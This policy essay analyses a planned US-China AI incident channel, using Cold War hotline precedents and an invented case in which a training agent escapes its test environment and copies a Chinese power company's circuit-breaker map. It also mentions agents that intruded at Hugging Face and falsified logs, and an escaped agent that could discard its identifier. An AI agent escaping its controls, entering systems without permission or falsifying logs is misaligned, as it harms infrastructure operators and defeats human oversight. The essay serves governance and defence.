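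Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced an agreement about military AI in a television interview the next day. He said both that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing its route, but the second might not cover a drone sinking a patrol boat. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) takes from Xinhua, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

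"Involved" is also a weak word, since an officer who only switches a system on in the morning is involved in whatever it does that afternoon. The 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden was narrower, because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but firmer, because it referred to human control. Trump also said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports, he did not explain what these would be or when negotiations would begin.

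Another session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc* reports that in early December the two governments had still not announced whether the channel was working. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for a hotline between the West and China. She argued that if a technical fault disrupted essential services in several countries at once, governments could mistake it for a deliberate act.

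### What would count as an incident, and who would answer

The White House announced the channel without giving a starting date. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement also left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would share. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an incident might be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

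The specialists VOA interviewed in the autumn had quite different views on which incidents would trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. If the intrusions at Hugging Face and Medicare had happened between the United States and China, both would have required a warning under Triolo's trigger, but probably neither would have under Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates deliberate attacks from accidents during AI research, which could include a model escaping its controls without touching anyone else's network.

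A fixed threshold is easier to check, but it forces a duty officer to choose between full alarm and silence. Liu Chong of CICIR, a research institute in Beijing, prefers to grade changes in risk and levels of response instead of relying on an abstract red line. An invented scheme of this kind might have four levels:

| Level | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent leaves its test environment but enters no foreign system | Report it in a monthly summary |
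| 2 | An agent enters a foreign system without permission | Warn the other side within 24 hours |
| 3 | An agent could interfere with electricity, hospitals or banks | Warn within one hour and keep the line open |
| 4 | An agent touches nuclear command systems | The two leaders speak at once |

The top level follows Sisson's view that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. A graded scheme lets officials discuss small events before a large one happens, and a rise from two Level 1 events a month to ten would be informative even if none caused harm. However, every boundary between levels is also a threshold. The two governments would have to agree, for example, whether the foreign agent that copied a map of the power company's circuit breakers without touching them belongs at Level 2 or Level 3.

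Under any scheme, a government can only pass on warnings it has received. Triolo argues that both countries would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. In the Medicare case, the Australian government learned of the access 84 days after it happened. If the portal had been Chinese and OpenAI had taken as long to tell the US government, even the fastest hotline could not have warned China any sooner.

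It is also unclear who would staff the line. Triolo suggests technical specialists from existing safety institutes or new regulators. For now, the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Bessent and He lead it, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, and neither commands a cyber defence unit. The two sides also agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. An AI agent found in a power grid might be a company's mistake or a military attack, and in the first hours nobody would know which of the two lines to use.

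Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the two leaders will not be enough. It argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action, the result will be "a channel rather than a process". The channel may also be fragile because it is part of the trade talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. If a similar dispute later stops the trade talks, the AI dialogue might stop with them.

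### Earlier hotlines and their record

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged letters that took hours to transmit, decode and translate. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than a telephone because written messages are harder to misunderstand than speech and give the reader time to think. Operators tested it every hour with harmless passages of literature. Its cable was vulnerable (a Finnish farmer once ploughed through it), so in 1971 the two sides agreed to add satellite circuits.

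The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. Soviet commanders might have taken those aircraft for the start of an American intervention. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying, and Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt. The warning was short and specific, it reached Moscow quickly enough to be useful, and Johnson received confirmation.

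A hotline can carry false statements as quickly as true ones. When President Carter used the US-Soviet hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, even though Soviet forces had just killed the head of that government.

The 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war specified when to use the direct line between Washington and Moscow. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised advance notice of missile tests that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other. These clauses are a useful model for AI because they cover a government's own mistakes as well as its rival's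 acts. Their weakness is that they require immediate notice only if there could be a risk of war, and a government that has just caught its own mistake has good reason to decide that there was none. In November 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a false Soviet attack, and Brezhnev afterwards complained to Carter in a secret message about the danger of such errors.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more everyday danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other, cutting across each other's paths and occasionally colliding. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, and not to shine searchlights onto their bridges, as American aircraft had done to the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962. They also agreed to use signals and give notice of dangerous exercises, and they met every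 year to review complaints. Serious incidents became much less common. But the agreement couldn't settle disputes over what each side was entitled to do. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ships that had entered Black Sea waters the Soviet Union claimed.

The navies had several advantages that an AI channel would lack. Both belonged to states, officers on each side understood the other's work, and a captain could see which ship had turned towards him. AI agents often belong to private companies, and their victims may not be able to tell where they came from. The navies' list of forbidden manoeuvres is probably easier to copy. Governments could agree, for instance, that no developer may rehearse an attack on another country's live power grid, just as their navies agreed not to rehearse attacks by aiming guns at each other's ships.

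Washington and Beijing have a less successful record with each other. Their 1998 military maritime agreement provided for regular meetings but set few rules of conduct. In 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided anyway, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for 11 days. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled the maritime talks along with other military meetings, and they did not resume until April 2024. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, nevertheless take the maritime talks as a precedent for a standing AI dialogue. They argue that such arrangements can last if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in them. The break after Pelosi's visit suggests that these conditions are not always enough, because China stopped the meetings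 to show displeasure over something else.

The telephone lines worked no better. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had used its hotline to Beijing, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023 the American military shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined the call, and its defence ministry later said that the American action had not created a suitable atmosphere. In April 2023 North Korea stopped answering South Korea's routine twice-daily calls.

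In these cases the equipment seems to have worked, and refusing to answer was part of the message. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, therefore calls for "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Regular calls would not guarantee an answer, but if the line rang every week, picking it up would not require a political decision.

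Cyber hotlines come closest to the new channel. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk centres for warnings about cyber incidents, and in 2015 Obama and Xi agreed on a hotline for disputes over requests to investigate cybercrime. On 31 October 2016 Washington used the Russian channel to warn Moscow about interference in the American election, and received a noncommittal reply. The channel delivered the message, but an incident line is most useful when both governments want the incident to stop. Moscow had little reason to help, because the interference wasn't an accident it wanted to clear up.

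### Which error each measure prevents

Shared definitions address cases where one government stays silent because it thinks nothing has happened, and the other takes the silence as hostile. The American and Chinese governments are likely to disagree about what counts as an incident. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the ruling party as well as to international security, so it might treat a foreign model that spreads political criticism as an incident, while Washington would see ordinary speech. Examples may work better than a definition. The two offices could each rate the same 50 invented events independently, compare the results, and discuss the events they rated differently before a real incident occurred.

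Agent identification prevents the defender from blaming the wrong party. Each agent would carry a signed identifier, registered to a developer with a telephone number answered day and night. Without an identifier, the defender has only a denial, and both innocent and guilty governments would deny an attack. Suppose the defender puts the chance that an intrusion is deliberate at 20 percent. A denial alone would not change that estimate. But suppose an innocent government could produce a matching identifier and the agent's records within a day in 60 percent of cases, while an attacker could fake them in 5 percent. If the defender receives this evidence, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to 2 percent (0.01 out of 0.49).

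If no explanation arrives, the chance rises to 37 percent. Once a good channel leads defenders to expect a prompt explanation, a government that doesn't yet know what happened looks guiltier than it would have without the channel. Washington would have been in that position for nine days after the Hugging Face attack began.

Advance notice of tests is meant to keep a defender from mistaking an experiment for an attack. A developer would say when it planned to run agents with hacking tools, from which network addresses, and whom to call. The notice must reach the people monitoring for attacks. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket carrying Norwegian instruments for studying the northern lights. It resembled an American submarine-launched missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, the first known activation during an alert. Norway had told Russia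 about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

Confirmation of receipt guards against the same breakdown during an incident. The American notice about practice depth charges in 1962 went to the Soviet government, but the submarine commanders later said they had never received it. If each message has a 10 percent chance of being lost, a sender that hears nothing back can't tell whether the warning was lost (10 percent) or arrived and the confirmation was lost (9 percent), so it should repeat the warning. Three attempts reduce the chance that none gets through to one in a thousand, provided the failures are independent. A machine's automatic receipt shows only that the equipment is on, so the confirmation should come from a named person who repeats the main facts and states who else has received them.

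A delay before any response protects the defender from acting on facts that are about to change. It may prevent a mistaken retaliation, whereas a forgiving rule limits the damage afterward. The right length for the delay is hard to set, because even 72 hours would have been too short in July, yet an actual attacker could do a great deal of harm in that time. The defender could make the length depend on the other government's conduct, for example by waiting 12 hours by default and another 12 each time that government reports specific progress in its search. The defender can keep the intruder disconnected while it waits.

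Human review is meant to catch a machine's mistaken judgements. If the guarding agent wrongly labels 5 of 100 harmless visits as attacks, a reviewer who catches four of those mistakes leaves one false alarm. The reviewer can do that only by looking at the original records, because someone who reads only the agent's summary will tend to agree with it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A rule that only requires a person to be "involved" would not prevent this.

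### An invented notification

In this hypothetical case, an American company is training a model on hacking tasks. One of its agents leaves the test environment, reaches a provincial power company in China and copies a map of the circuit breakers, but switches nothing off. The two governments use the four levels above, a register of identifiers and a 12-hour delay.

| Time after detection | What happens |
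|---|---|
| 0:00 | The power company's guarding agent detects the intruder, disconnects it and records its identifier |
| 0:20 | A Chinese duty officer checks the original logs, rates the event Level 3 and sends a warning with the time, the identifier and the files copied |
| 0:25 | An American duty officer repeats these details back and gives her name |
| 0:50 | She looks up the identifier and telephones the developer |
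| 2:15 | The developer finds the agent, stops the whole training run and preserves its records |
| 3:30 | Washington replies that a private company's test went wrong, sends matching records and promises an update at nine hours |
| 9:00 | The update lists two more Chinese addresses that the agent tried to enter |
| 11:00 | Chinese investigators find the same two attempts in their own logs, and a senior official decides against any response |

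The update at nine hours may do more to calm the situation than the first reply. In it, Washington discloses two other attempts that Chinese investigators had not known about. A government covering up an attack probably would not have volunteered them, so the disclosure makes Washington's account somewhat more credible.

But the exchange could have gone wrong at almost any step. If the American officer had rated a copied map Level 2, she would have had 24 hours to reply, twice as long as the Chinese side was prepared to wait. Both officers would have been following the agreed table. A government could also exploit the levels through salami tactics, collecting a network's secrets in a series of intrusions that each stay at Level 1 or 2. Or it could rate everything its rival does at Level 3, until the rival's officers stopped taking the calls seriously.

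The identifier might have been missing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs, so an agent that had escaped its developer's control might also discard or copy an identifier. Models whose weights anyone can download will run on many unregistered computers. The worst case is that a third country attaches a stolen identifier to a real attack. The American developer would check its records and truthfully deny involvement, but the denial would contradict Beijing's evidence. A register therefore has to let developers cancel stolen identifiers, and defenders should treat a match as a reason to telephone, not as proof of guilt.

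Notice of the training run would not have listed the power company, because the developer never meant to access its systems, but it would still have helped the officer find the right person quickly. A government that planned a real attack could abuse the system by announcing tests every week, so that its intrusions would look like accidents. A notice should therefore not excuse anything that happens outside the addresses it names. Developers may also resist giving notice, since a schedule of hacking tests shows rivals roughly how far a model has progressed.

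The confirmation five minutes after the warning shows that one officer received it. The repeated facts don't help much if the person who decides whether to retaliate or reveal the company's role is someone else, who is asleep or on a plane. A government could also confirm every message within minutes and then do nothing, to keep the other side waiting. China could limit this by extending the delay only in return for specific progress, such as receiving the agent's records, and not for another promise to investigate.

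An attacker that knew about the 12-hour delay could also use it to enter other networks, perhaps with a copy of the agent that the first victim had not yet seen. Disconnecting the intruder at once removes much of this advantage, but the defender can disconnect only what it has found. No government would have waited the full 12 hours if the power had gone out after four, so the agreed delay should probably end when serious harm begins. That exception brings back some of the danger, since a blackout might have an unrelated cause.

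The last safeguard is a senior official who reviews the machine's recommendation before any response. This review is useful if the official can question the investigators and has the authority to decide against responding. It is much less useful if the official has only 90 seconds, or if deciding not to respond would end the official's career while a mistaken response would not. Review can also obscure who is responsible, because the official can blame the machine's recommendation and its operators can blame the official who approved it.

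Beijing would also have revealed how quickly its power company detects an intruder and which files it considers sensitive, and Washington would have handed over records that might expose a developer's methods or an unknown flaw in common software. A government could send false warnings to find out which American companies were testing what. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could reveal less by exchanging only a short list of times, addresses and file names at first, but such a list is easier to fake than full records, so the defender would learn less from it.

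Washington and Beijing could rehearse an exchange like this one without settling their disagreements about chips, Taiwan or who should lead in AI. A rehearsal would show whether the American officer can reach a developer at night and whether both sides rate a copied map the same way, but not whether Beijing would answer after another visit to Taiwan like Pelosi's, or whether Washington would admit to the two extra addresses.
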